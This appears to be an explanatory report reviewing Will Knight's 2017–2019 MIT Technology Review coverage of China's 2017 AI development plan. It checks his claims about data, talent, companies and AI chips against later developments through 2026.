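# Will Knight's Reporting on China's AI Ambitions for MIT Technology Review, 2017 to 2019

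## What did China announce in 2017, and how did Will Knight come to cover it?

Will Knight is a journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) for *MIT Technology Review*, the magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the years when China's government made the technology a national priority. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 and aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. That October Knight published a long feature from China, "China's AI Awakening", and he kept writing about the subject until he left the magazine in late 2019.

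Knight joined MIT Technology Review in 2008 from *New Scientist*, a British science weekly, and rose to senior editor for AI, according to the magazine's profile *Will Knight*. In a short autobiographical note, Chineasy's *Will Knight*, he says he first went to China in 2015 to write about the country's growing skill in robotics, and decided to learn some of the language before going back. Knight (2015), in *China wants robots to replace millions of low-paid workers*, described the government's plans for automating factories. Knight (2016), in *China Is Building a Robot Army of Model Workers*, opened with about 15 workers in Shanghai staring at a robot arm that had stopped working. By February 2017 he had visited the Beijing offices of Face++, a face-recognition startup, for MIT Technology Review's *Paying With Your Face* (2017). He had therefore been reporting from China for about two years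 when the plan appeared. He later became a senior writer at WIRED, according to Stanford HAI's profile *Will Knight*.

### The text of the plan

The State Council completed the document on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The most commonly used English version is *Full Translation*, by four China specialists (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017). The State Council began by arguing that AI is a field of international competition and a new engine for an economy whose older sources of growth are weakening, and that it could also help with an ageing population and with keeping social order. It then listed China's strengths and weaknesses. China ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents, and the State Council considered it a leader in voice and visual recognition. But China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and it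 had far too few top researchers.

The State Council set targets in three steps. Each step has a target size for the "core" AI industry (roughly, the sale of AI itself) and a much larger one for the related industries that AI would drive. The translators call this size "scale", which analysts commonly read as yearly revenue. The dollar figures below use about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, the rate in spring 2017.

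| By | Standing in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($145 billion) |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan ($58 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($725 billion) |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading; "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan ($145 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.45 trillion) |

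For the core industry, this means growth of about 21 percent a year through the 2020s. The plan also includes ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, the beginnings of a body of AI law and of official safety assessment by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030. It lists national defence among the uses of AI for both 2025 and 2030.

The often-quoted phrase about the "primary" centre is ambiguous. The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean either "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to settle the matter. MERICS, a German research institute on China, translates the goal as becoming a "major AI innovation center", a status China could share with the United States, whereas becoming the main centre would mean surpassing it. The words just before, about world-leading levels, favour the stronger reading, but translations of those words differ too. China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划*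 (2017), a summary on a Chinese law site, describes the goal as being "generally" world-leading by 2030, a qualifier that the fuller translation omits.

### What such a plan does

China's State Council issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) with a cover notice instructing every provincial-level government, every ministry and every institution under the council's direct control to implement the plan carefully. A document of this type mainly serves to tell officials what their superiors now care about and companies which projects are likely to find favour.

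The State Council's plan gave no total for spending in its chapter on resources. It told officials to use existing funds, draw in private capital and let the market play the dominant part in allocating money. Elsewhere it promised tax relief for small AI firms. It also created an implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology and called for yearly assessments. Other ministries then wrote more concrete papers. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives one of them in English, a three-year action plan in which the industry ministry set measurable goals up to 2020. The effort also included technical standards. Knight reported in *China wants to shape the global future of artificial intelligence* (2018) that academics, company researchers and government experts had met in Beijing in November 2017 to discuss AI policy, and that China seemed to want a hand in writing the technology's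 standards worldwide.

The translators did not fully agree on how much difference the plan would make. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre compared it unfavourably with the Moon landing, which had a single clear objective. He thought the plan was closer to a wish list, with some passages included only to keep rival departments happy. Even so, he expected considerable resources to follow, since officials had spent political capital on drafting it. In the same brief, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster suggested that the science ministry was partly trying to stay relevant. In their view, private companies had the data and could pay for the talent, so China might well lead in several applications by 2030, but not because of the plan. Elsa Kania took the plan more seriously as a programme and thought China might surpass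 the United States.

Triolo and Webster have the stronger case on the narrower question of who moved first. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) reports that China's technology giants were investing heavily well before the government set any targets. *China's AI Ambitions*, by the European Chamber, which lobbies for European firms in China, fairly states the middle position that a State Council paper does not guarantee success, but that such papers have a record of getting local governments and private companies to act quickly.

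Knight's own view was close to this. In the October 2017 feature, which opens the Japanese collection MIT Technology Review's *China Tech* (2018), he wrote that the government's call would speed up something already under way. He cited high-speed rail as a case where Beijing had announced a technological goal and reached it. He also quoted Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who had run AI at the search company Baidu, on how seriously everyone in China takes such a signal. Knight's account of the money is open to question. He wrote that the government planned to put tens of billions of dollars into AI (trillions of yen in the Japanese edition). He may have been drawing on other announcements, but the plan contains no such sum. Its large yuan figures are for the hoped-for size of the industry, not public spending.

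### Knight's version of the targets

Knight summarized the three steps in one sentence, saying that Chinese AI would match the West's within three years, Chinese researchers would be making major breakthroughs by 2025, and Chinese AI would be the envy of the world by 2030. He got the dates and the general meaning right, but his wording changes the targets slightly, which matters for anyone who wants to check them later.

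The State Council's target for 2020 referred to "globally advanced levels", but Knight wrote "the West", which turned a general standard into a contest with a named opponent. This was a reasonable inference, given how much the State Council wrote about international competition. For 2025, he included the breakthroughs but left out that only some technologies and applications were meant to lead the world by then. He also left out the goal of making AI the main force for upgrading Chinese industry.

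For 2030, by contrast, Knight's phrase "the envy of the world" is livelier but much vaguer than the State Council's "primary AI innovation center." People can use papers, products or the quality of the best models to argue about which country is the main centre of AI innovation, but they have no way to measure envy. Knight's sentence also omits the laws, the military uses and the yuan targets, which are the only part of the plan with numbers. A magazine writer summarizing a long government document in a paragraph has to leave out most of it, but the State Council's wording is the better standard for judging whether China met its goals.

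### Poker in Hainan, Go in Wuzhen

Knight opened the feature with a card game rather than the plan. On Hainan, a tropical island province in southern China, a program called Lengpudashi ("cold poker master") was beating its human opponents. Spice (2017) reports in *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Chinese Poker Players* that the program played 36,000 hands of two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em over five days in April 2017. It faced a team of six, led by a Shanghai venture capitalist who had won a World Series of Poker bracelet, and finished $792,327 ahead in virtual chips. The prize was 2 million yuan (about $290,000) in real money, as Meng reported in *AI bot and humans in Texas Hold'Em showdown in Hainan*. Knight described a larger and more colourful field of opponents, including entrepreneurs and a television personality, so he may have had in mind more than the prize match.

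Knight's point was that the program was American. Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown had written it at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and during the match it ran on a supercomputer in the same city. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese AI investor who had earlier headed Google's business in China, organised the event, and Knight reported that millions watched online. He noted that the program had stirred far less excitement in the United States. Knight portrayed China as very eager for AI and frustrated at having to import the program.

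A second foreign program did the same thing at a more prominent event the next month. AlphaGo, from Google's sister company DeepMind, played Go against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen. Reuters reported in Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game of Go* (2017) that Chinese officials attended the first game on 23 May, along with Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, which was hoping to return to the Chinese market. Ke began by placing a stone on a corner point that AlphaGo favours but human players seldom choose so early. In *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) interpreted this as an attempt to use AlphaGo's own style against it. Ke lost all three games, and only the first was close enough to need counting, according to the International Go Federation's *The Curtain comes down on Ke jie-AlphaGo Match*. Chinese authorities had forbidden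 domestic websites to broadcast the match. Knight was in Beijing that week, and at Lee's new AI institute he noticed a Go board on which engineers were trying out the moves.

The State Council finished its plan six weeks after the last game. The match probably didn't prompt the plan, since a document that needed the agreement of so many departments must have taken longer than that to prepare. But it did make the subject vivid for Chinese officials and foreign reporters.

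### Deep learning

AlphaGo relied on deep learning, the method behind the AI boom that Knight was covering. A deep-learning system is a network of simple computing units arranged in many layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. To recognise a face, the network takes in the picture as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes them on, until the last layer produces a guess. During training, software compares the guess with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After millions of these corrections, the network gets good at the task, although no programmer wrote a rule for what a face looks like. Knight contrasted deep learning with the step-by-step logic of ordinary software in *China has never had a real chip industry* (2018).

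The method needs many examples, which is why Lee could tell Chinese students at MIT, in a talk Knight attended, that China's larger stores of data would make up for its shortage of top researchers. It also needs a vast amount of simple arithmetic done in parallel, which graphics processors do better than general-purpose chips.

Neither game is much evidence for Lee's argument, because no amount of shopping records or street-camera footage would have helped either program. Lengpudashi worked out its strategy without deep learning. It used algorithms from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, and improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo did use deep networks, but it learned from games of Go, including many it played against itself.

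### Which articles are Knight's

Other reporters also covered China for MIT Technology Review in these years, and their work is easily credited to Knight. According to the magazine's index, Yiting Sun wrote the October 2017 report on Alibaba's $15 billion research academy and the September 2018 piece on the company's bets on AI chips and quantum computing. Karen Hao wrote about Alibaba's voice assistant in December 2018, and in January 2019 about how many Chinese AI firms have funding ties to Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent. Knight's report on his own visit to Alibaba's laboratory appeared in March 2018. He also has bylines on three pieces in MIT Technology Review Italia (dates marked "Italy" below are that edition's) and on *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* (Knight, 2019), a much-cited article about research papers.

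| Date | Article | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | *China wants robots to replace millions of low-paid workers* | State plans for factory automation |
| 26 April 2016 | *China Is Building a Robot Army of Model Workers* | Robots in Chinese factories |
| 22 February 2017 | *Paying With Your Face* | Face recognition in daily use |
| 10 October 2017 | *China's AI Awakening* | The 2017 plan, companies and investors |
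| 31 January 2018 | *China and the US are bracing for an AI showdown—in the cloud* | Rival Chinese and American firms renting out AI services |
| 7 March 2018 | *Inside the Chinese lab that plans to rewire the world with AI* | Alibaba's research |
| March 2018 | *China wants to shape the global future of artificial intelligence* | Technical standards |
| October 2018 (Italy) | Report on Huawei | Two new AI chips |
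| October 2018 (Italy) | Article on cooperation | Whether China and the US might work together on AI |
| 14 December 2018 | *China has never had a real chip industry* | AI chips and dependence on imports |
| January 2019 (Italy) | Interview with Yasheng Huang | An MIT professor on China and the US |
| March 2019 | *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* | Counts of the most-cited papers |
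| 31 July 2019 | *This autonomous bicycle shows China's rising expertise in AI chips* | A Chinese research chip |

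## Did state support, data and talent bring Chinese companies level, as Knight expected?

In his October 2017 feature, "China's AI Awakening", Knight surveyed companies and argued that there were good reasons to believe China would carry out the 2017 plan. Its government had already done something similar with high-speed rail. The country had plenty of talented engineers and scientists. Companies could collect and use data with few obstacles, and had built databases that no other country had. Business leaders also took up new technology faster than their counterparts in the West. Knight concluded that the West may have invented AI, but the technology's future was taking shape in China.

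By December 2026 the best Chinese models were a few months behind the best American models that the public could use, so Knight was right that the gap would narrow. He was less accurate about the reasons, since data mattered a good deal less than he thought, though engineers mattered at least as much. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the companies that did most to narrow the gap, did not exist when he wrote.

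### Beijing and Shenzhen in 2017

Kai-Fu Lee's new institute in Beijing overlooked the campuses of Peking University and Tsinghua University. It had about 30 full-time staff and planned to have more than 100 within a year. Lee devoted roughly 80 percent of its money and projects to commercial uses of AI because he thought thousands of Chinese businesses, including the big state-owned ones, were technologically backward and ready for an overhaul.

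SenseTime was the most prominent of the Beijing startups. Researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong founded it in 2014 to sell computer vision, software that interprets images, and its customers included the state-owned phone company China Mobile. In July 2017 it raised $410 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. One of its directors, a former Microsoft developer named Luan, told Knight that she had moved back after a friend at a Chinese startup described getting a million users in a few days. The founder, Tang Xiao'ou, said that the company's Chinese name refers to the Shang dynasty, a time when China led the world, and that China would lead again.

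Knight was impressed by Baidu's speech recognition. He wrote that Microsoft had built a system with human-level performance in 2016, and that few Western critics or reporters knew Baidu had done the same a year earlier. This comparison is somewhat generous to Baidu, because the two companies ran different tests. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, from December 2015, did better than human transcribers on short voice queries in Mandarin but worse than people on noisy or heavily accented English. Microsoft tested its system on recorded telephone conversations in English. Baidu had told Speech Technology, a trade magazine, when discussing its previous system, that it still saw "a large gap" between the best machines and people. Deep Speech 2 is also an awkward example of Chinese AI, since many of the researchers behind it worked at Baidu's laboratory in California.

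At Tencent, in Shenzhen, Knight drew a different lesson. The company had modelled WeChat on an American messaging service and then turned it into something much bigger, so a firm could come late to a technology and still have great influence. Tencent was late to AI too. Fortune (2017) reported that it had set up its AI laboratory only in April 2016 and had more than 50 researchers and 200 engineers there. (Fortune also gives WeChat's 889 million users as a monthly figure. The Japanese edition of Knight's feature in MIT Technology Review has the same number as a daily one.)

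### Alibaba and the race between clouds

Knight visited Alibaba's headquarters in Hangzhou in January 2018 and published *Inside the Chinese lab that plans to rewire the world with AI* (2018) that March. Alibaba had promised to spend $15 billion over three years on a new research institute, the DAMO Academy. The company had spent $2.6 billion on research and development in 2017, and Knight calculated that DAMO would roughly triple that, to more than $7 billion a year. AI was the largest of the institute's subjects, which also included quantum computing and computer security.

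Knight's best evidence of progress was that Alibaba's program had scored higher than the average person on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a test in which programs answer questions about passages of English. He immediately added that the result was "a bit deceptive", because the program did not actually understand what it was reading. He was right to add this, since every answer in that test is a stretch of words from the passage, and a program can do very well by learning to find the likeliest stretch. He was more struck by how quickly Alibaba had got there, having submitted its first entry only in September 2017.

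Knight also forecast in the article that the real race in AI between China and the United States would be between their big cloud companies, which rent out computing power and software over the internet. He thought whoever dominated this business would have a large say in how people everywhere used AI. Alibaba was the fifth-largest cloud provider in the world. It already supplied the speech and face recognition in Shanghai's subway ticket machines, and had just agreed to provide traffic monitoring in Malaysia.

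Knight was about half right. Cloud companies did become the main suppliers of computing power for AI, and Alibaba and Google build leading models. But several of the most important models came from specialist laboratories without cloud businesses, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Knight also did not foresee open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on an American cloud or their own machines. Chinese AI can therefore spread abroad even if Alibaba's cloud gains no customers there.

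Most of the people Knight quoted had an interest in the story. In his account of Beijing, these were Lee, who was recruiting for his institute, Tang and Luan of SenseTime, and Andrew Ng, who had left Baidu earlier that year. At Alibaba he quoted two employees and two outsiders, the Stanford doctoral student who ran the reading test and a Harvard Business School professor. Neither outsider criticized the company. When Lee's firm, Sinovation Ventures, published a talk he gave at MIT in November 2017, it opened by citing the magazine's feature to support the idea that China's AI would soon overtake America's. Knight also did some checking himself. When a machine in a Beijing restaurant photographed him and supposedly used AI to work out how healthy he was, he told his readers that this seemed completely impossible.

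### Did China meet its targets?

High-speed rail was a fair example of what the Chinese state can do, but it is a weak guide to AI. *Shooting the Suns*, in The Ideas Letter, reports that China built 40,000 km of track in under sixteen years. Engineers in Japan and France had shown how to build fast railways decades earlier, and a state-owned railway could order the track and count the kilometres. No ministry could order the most capable AI in 2017, because nobody knew which research would produce it.

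China aimed to be in step with globally advanced levels by 2020. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford who translated Chinese writing on AI, put the country's overall AI capability at about half that of the United States. By the end of 2020, Chinese companies were level in face and speech recognition but behind in language models, which turned out to be the more important field. OpenAI had described GPT-3 that spring, and Chinese groups announced models of comparable size only in 2021.

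China's 2025 target for its core AI industry was about $58 billion. In *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*, an article for TIME, Campbell (2026) gives an estimate of $160–170 billion for that year and counts more than 5,300 AI firms. On those figures, the industry was nearly three times its 2025 target and had already passed the 2030 target.

The yuan targets are the easiest to check but probably the least informative, because the size of the AI industry depends on what counts as part of it. An early 2025 profile of Lee in The Wire China cited data from the research firm Glass.AI in which China's AI sector was a quarter the size of America's and about the same size as the United Kingdom's. That is hard to reconcile with a $160 billion industry unless the two counts use very different definitions. Officials with a revenue target to reach have good reason to prefer a broad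 definition.

By 2025 China also led the world in some technologies, as the plan required, because its companies made the best open-weight models. It is doubtful whether China had made the breakthroughs in basic theory that the plan also required. DeepSeek's engineers found much cheaper ways to train and run large models, but they were improving the transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models use.

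It is also unclear how much credit the government deserves for this success. Beijing chose fifteen companies as "national AI teams", each to lead one sector. The encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence industry in China* lists Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and SenseTime among them. DeepSeek was not one of the fifteen. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund manager, founded it in 2023 and paid for it out of his fund's profits.

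The state did not always support the companies, either. Knight counted its commitment to AI as an advantage for Alibaba, but in November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders have moved between promoting growth and tightening control since 2017, depending on how strong they thought the economy and the country's technology were. Knight described only the promotion of growth, the part of the cycle he could see at the time.

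### The argument about data

In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Lee argued forcefully that data gave China an advantage, comparing data to oil and calling China the new Saudi Arabia. Knight accepted a milder version of this argument. In the feature, he pointed to face recognition as a product of China's large databases. In the Alibaba article, he described how Alipay, which had more than 520 million users, judged people's creditworthiness partly from their purchases and social connections, a practice Western rules would not allow.

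For face recognition the argument was sound, since a company with police forces and banks as customers can get more pictures to train on. Ding questioned how far it applied beyond such cases. Ding (2019), a list of lessons from a year of translating, drew on an essay by the Chinese investment writer Li Guofei, who had interviewed Tencent insiders. Tencent's departments treated customer data as private property. The people who ran WeChat's advertising algorithms could not see the WeChat team's data, and the company still had only an imprecise picture of its users. A country, or even a company, may therefore hold a great deal of data without being able to train on it.

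Ding also rejected the comparison with oil in an interview with the McKinsey Global Institute, because researchers can generate simulated data and find ways to learn from smaller sets, which no one can do with oil. He also objected to the claim that Chinese people do not care about privacy, and pointed to disputes over it between Chinese companies. China later passed a Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, which supported his view. He told 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream* that the social credit system, which Knight had mentioned as a plan to score citizens' everyday behaviour, was in practice a low-tech set of blacklists that did not use machine learning. MIT Technology Review gave Ding space for these corrections in April 2019, as The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) noted.

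Language models settled most of the dispute in Ding's favour. Such a model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text from websites, books and computer code. Laboratories anywhere can gather most of that text, and far more of it is in English than in Chinese. Payment records and street-camera footage are nearly useless for training these models. The next advance depended even less on data from customers. In early 2025 DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason largely by having it attempt mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The model made many attempts at each problem and training reinforced the correct ones, so it produced much of its own training material.

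Tencent, the owner of WeChat, offers the clearest evidence that data about people's daily lives did not decide who had the best model in China. In February 2025 it began offering some users of its Yuanbao chatbot a choice between its own Hunyuan model and DeepSeek's, as Fortune (2025) reported. DeepSeek was a small company with no mass-market product until the previous month.

A weaker form of the data argument may survive. Tencent now wants AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to go through WeChat whenever they pay for something or book a journey. According to CIW's *Tencent's AI gamble runs through WeChat*, the company is presenting itself as the link between agents and services rather than as a leading model developer, and the app's 1.4 billion users protect its position. But having those customers and services helps Tencent sell AI more than it helps anyone build it.

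### Engineers and early adopters

Knight's point about talent has held up best. In 2017 even Lee admitted that China was short of top researchers. By the time of the Wire China profile, China was producing nearly half of the world's AI talent, according to the research group MacroPolo. Liang of DeepSeek studied in China, at Zhejiang University. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, studied at Tsinghua and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

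Yang's career is one example of the ties between American and Chinese AI, which are easy to overlook in a story about two rival countries. Ding traced much of Chinese AI to Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which Lee had set up in 1998. The laboratory had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, and over 500 of them were working at large Chinese technology companies. An American company had thus trained a good deal of the talent that Knight counted among China's strengths.

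Quick adoption has held up too. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, find that AI in China has moved rapidly from pilot projects to use across the whole economy. But using a technology widely is different from inventing it. Ding cited a Chinese commentator who thought that, of the four giants, only Baidu and Huawei were really doing AI, because few Chinese companies were building the underlying software and chips. Someone walking through Beijing in 2017 would have seen little sign of that weakness amid so much adoption.

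### What became of the companies

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime on the Entity List, along with Megvii (the company behind Face++), the speech company iFlytek and five other Chinese technology firms. It accused them of taking part in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in western China. Knight had given the subject one sentence in the Alibaba article, about the use of SenseTime's software to track suspected dissidents, and had counted it among Chinese firms' advantages. Ding was more specific in April 2019, reporting that Megvii had become an official technical supporter of a police video laboratory in Xinjiang in 2017. In December 2019 Knight, by then at WIRED, reported on the troubles of China's face-recognition firms.

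SenseTime listed its shares in Hong Kong in December 2021, the same month the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. Its first profit in any reporting period came in the first half of 2026, when SenseTime (2026) reported 620 million yuan on revenue of 2.91 billion (about $400 million). The Chinese technology site DoNews attributes much of the profit to a higher valuation of SenseTime's stakes in other companies, and on the adjusted measure the company still lost 386 million yuan. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, found that 3.26 billion yuan of customers' debts to SenseTime, 46 percent of the total, were more than three years old. Knight saw SenseTime as a leader in face recognition, but it has survived largely by switching to generative AI, which makes text and images. Its growth has come from that business, which now brings in nearly 80 percent of revenue.

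Baidu had the longest head start. It had organised itself around deep learning since 2014, and in August 2022 two large cities allowed it to run taxis with no driver or safety supervisor, according to Lancaster University. In March 2023 it became the first of China's big technology companies to present a rival to ChatGPT, with a chatbot called Ernie. The demonstrations were recorded, and Baidu's share price fell during the presentation. Baidu kept its Ernie models closed until DeepSeek's success, then released the weights of a version in June 2025. By then developers were paying more attention to other Chinese models.

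Tencent moved more slowly still. Osawa, Liu and Yang (2025) wrote in *Tencent Poaches ByteDance Researchers as China AI Race Heats Up* that for a couple of years it had seemed mostly to stay out of its rivals' competition to build the best models. Tencent has money to catch up, having put 31.9 billion yuan into capital spending in the first quarter of 2026.

Alibaba did best of the four, though not quite as it had planned. It closed DAMO's quantum-computing laboratory in 2023 and gave the equipment to Zhejiang University. Its success came from Qwen, a family of language models that its cloud division began releasing with open weights that August. Qwen became one of the most widely used model families in the world, and in July 2026 Alibaba previewed a version with 2.4 trillion parameters. Knight was right to pick Alibaba, and its cloud business in particular.

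### The gap in late 2026

Before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it was reasonable to think that Lee and Knight had been wrong. That month, The Wire China quoted Arun Sundararajan of New York University, who called the prediction that China would lead the world in AI premature and said the United States was dominating in both research and products. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the gap was narrower than Western countries had imagined and that they had no reliable way of tracking China's progress.

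The strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the strongest American ones closed, so the lag between open and closed models is a reasonable measure of the gap between the countries. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the same scores as Raschka, shows the lag shrinking from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

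*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a much longer lag, of four to six months where the test questions are public and eight to ten where they are private. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private ones are a better test of how it will perform on new tasks. The true gap is therefore probably longer than three months, and it may be hard to close completely. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a perpetual catch-up in which open models make existing abilities cheap while the best closed models keep adding new ones that people will pay for.

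## Could AI chips end China's dependence on foreign semiconductors?

China is years behind the United States in chips, though only months behind in AI models. Knight examined this weakness in *China has never had a real chip industry*, his December 2018 feature for MIT Technology Review. He thought AI might help China overcome it, because deep learning needed new kinds of chip and China could start designing them at about the same time as everyone else. He was largely right about design, and Chinese companies are on course to sell most of the AI chips that China buys in 2026. But China still cannot manufacture chips as good as Nvidia's, and AI has made this weakness matter more because the best AI chips need the most advanced factories in the world.

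### A translator in Tianjin

Knight opened the feature at the Tianjin offices of iFlytek, a speech-technology company, where a fake Donald Trump was praising the firm in Mandarin on a large screen. Jiang Tao, one of the founders, showed Knight around, speaking Mandarin into a hand-held device that translated it into English almost instantly. iFlytek wrote the algorithms, but other companies designed and made the chips. Knight thought China's dependence on foreign chips could cripple its AI plans.

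A chip's designers decide what circuits it contains and how they connect, and deliver the design as a set of computer files. A factory then builds those circuits in silicon. It coats a silicon disc with a light-sensitive material, projects part of the circuit pattern onto it, etches that pattern into the material underneath, and repeats this for dozens of layers, which must line up to within a few nanometres (billionths of a metre). Many companies do only one of these jobs. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips and pays the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them.

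Chinese entrepreneurs had taken many foreign products apart and copied them, but Knight explained that this does not work for an advanced chip, which has billions of transistors. Even someone who made a perfect copy would not learn how to design and manufacture the next chip. China had been trying for decades to build its own chip industry. The Cultural Revolution left the young industry in ruins, the equipment that companies imported in the 1980s soon went out of date, and in the 1990s electronics makers could easily buy better chips from abroad.

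Mark Li, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Knight that China's most advanced chipmakers were still at least five years behind. The government wanted Chinese chips to meet 80 percent of domestic demand by 2030, up from 33 percent in 2016. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed company, planned to spend $24 billion on a memory-chip site in Wuhan, and similar sums on sites in Nanjing and Chengdu.

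### Why AI looked like a fresh start

Most deep learning ran on graphics processors originally designed for video games. Companies everywhere were now designing chips for neural networks, so China had less catching up to do. Baidu and Alibaba had announced AI chip projects that year. Knight also thought China's AI expertise and data could give it an edge in design. Expertise was a good reason to think so, but data gives little advantage in chip design because a chip does much the same multiplications whether a network is learning from a million faces or a billion.

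The magazine's subtitle described China as having "a head start" in making specialised AI chips, but Knight made the weaker claim in the article that the country was "not hopelessly behind" in designing them.

In October 2018 MIT Technology Review Italia ran Knight's piece on two new Huawei chips, the Ascend 910 and 310, with a summary line about China's wish to break away from the American chip industry. Caixin Global's *Huawei Takes Aim at Google, Nvidia With New Microchips* (2018) reports Huawei's claim that the 910 packed more computing power into a single chip than any rival. In July 2019 Knight described in MIT Technology Review a wobbly bicycle that balanced itself, steered around obstacles and obeyed simple voice commands. Its chip, Tianjic, came from Luping Shi's group at Tsinghua University and combined a conventional processor with circuits loosely modelled on the brain. Knight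 concluded that Chinese researchers could make specialised AI chips "as well as anyone", although manufacturing the most advanced chips remained out of reach. One research chip is weak evidence that they could match anyone, but he was right to distinguish making specialised chips from manufacturing the most advanced ones.

Knight made two forecasts in the December feature. He wrote that "a trade war may only hasten China's ascent". Yungang Bao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had told him that American restrictions would probably speed up China's progress. In April 2018 Washington had banned ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from using American chips, which showed people in China how easily the United States could stop them. Knight also wrote that "China's march to advanced chipmaking is all but unstoppable", however fast it happened, because no true superpower could risk leaving such a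 technology to others. This explains why China would keep trying but doesn't show that it would succeed. Knight also gave no date, so nobody can strictly prove the forecast wrong.

### Designing the chips

Both forecasts have held up well on chip design. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites Bernstein's estimate that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to about 8 percent in 2026 and Huawei's to rise to about 50 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says its share was about 95 percent before the export controls.

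Cambricon, the startup that designed the AI part of Huawei's 2018 phone chip, had a harder time. Huawei had provided nearly all of Cambricon's revenue, then switched to its own designs. Cambricon listed its shares in Shanghai in 2020 and lost money every year until 2025, when demand for Chinese alternatives to Nvidia made it profitable. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate the country's market for AI servers.

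Horizon Robotics designs chips that run already trained neural networks in cars. Its founder, Kai Yu, who had also founded Baidu's deep-learning institute, told Knight that he had suggested in 2015 that Baidu make an AI chip, and left to start Horizon later that year. Volkswagen became a partner in 2022, and Horizon listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2024. A car's chip can be much less powerful than one for training a large language model, so Horizon is the best example of the fresh start Knight described, though it still relies on foundries (contract chipmakers) such as TSMC.

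iFlytek has changed too. After the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019, it turned to Chinese hardware, and since late 2023 it has trained its Spark language models on a computing platform that it built with Huawei.

### Manufacturing them

Knight saw that Huawei's Kirin 980 phone chip was both an achievement and a sign of weakness. Huawei had designed one of China's first chips with 7-nanometre features, but it relied on TSMC to make it. Fortune (2019) described the same dependence when Huawei launched the Ascend 910, and reported that two American suppliers of design software could no longer work with Huawei. In 2020, US sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC as well.

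Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading foundry. The densest chips need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error. Its best process falls roughly between those TSMC introduced in 2018 and 2020. By that measure, China is six to eight years behind, so the gap Li described has not closed.

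Manufacturing defects also limit how large designers can make each piece of silicon in a chip. If a factory leaves an average of D random defects per square centimetre, the share of pieces of area A with no defects is about e^(−D×A). If D is 0.2, about 26 percent of pieces measuring 665 square millimetres would work, roughly the size of the two main pieces in Huawei's best chip of 2025. About 45 percent would work at 400 square millimetres, the approximate size of those in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because it now depends more on SMIC.

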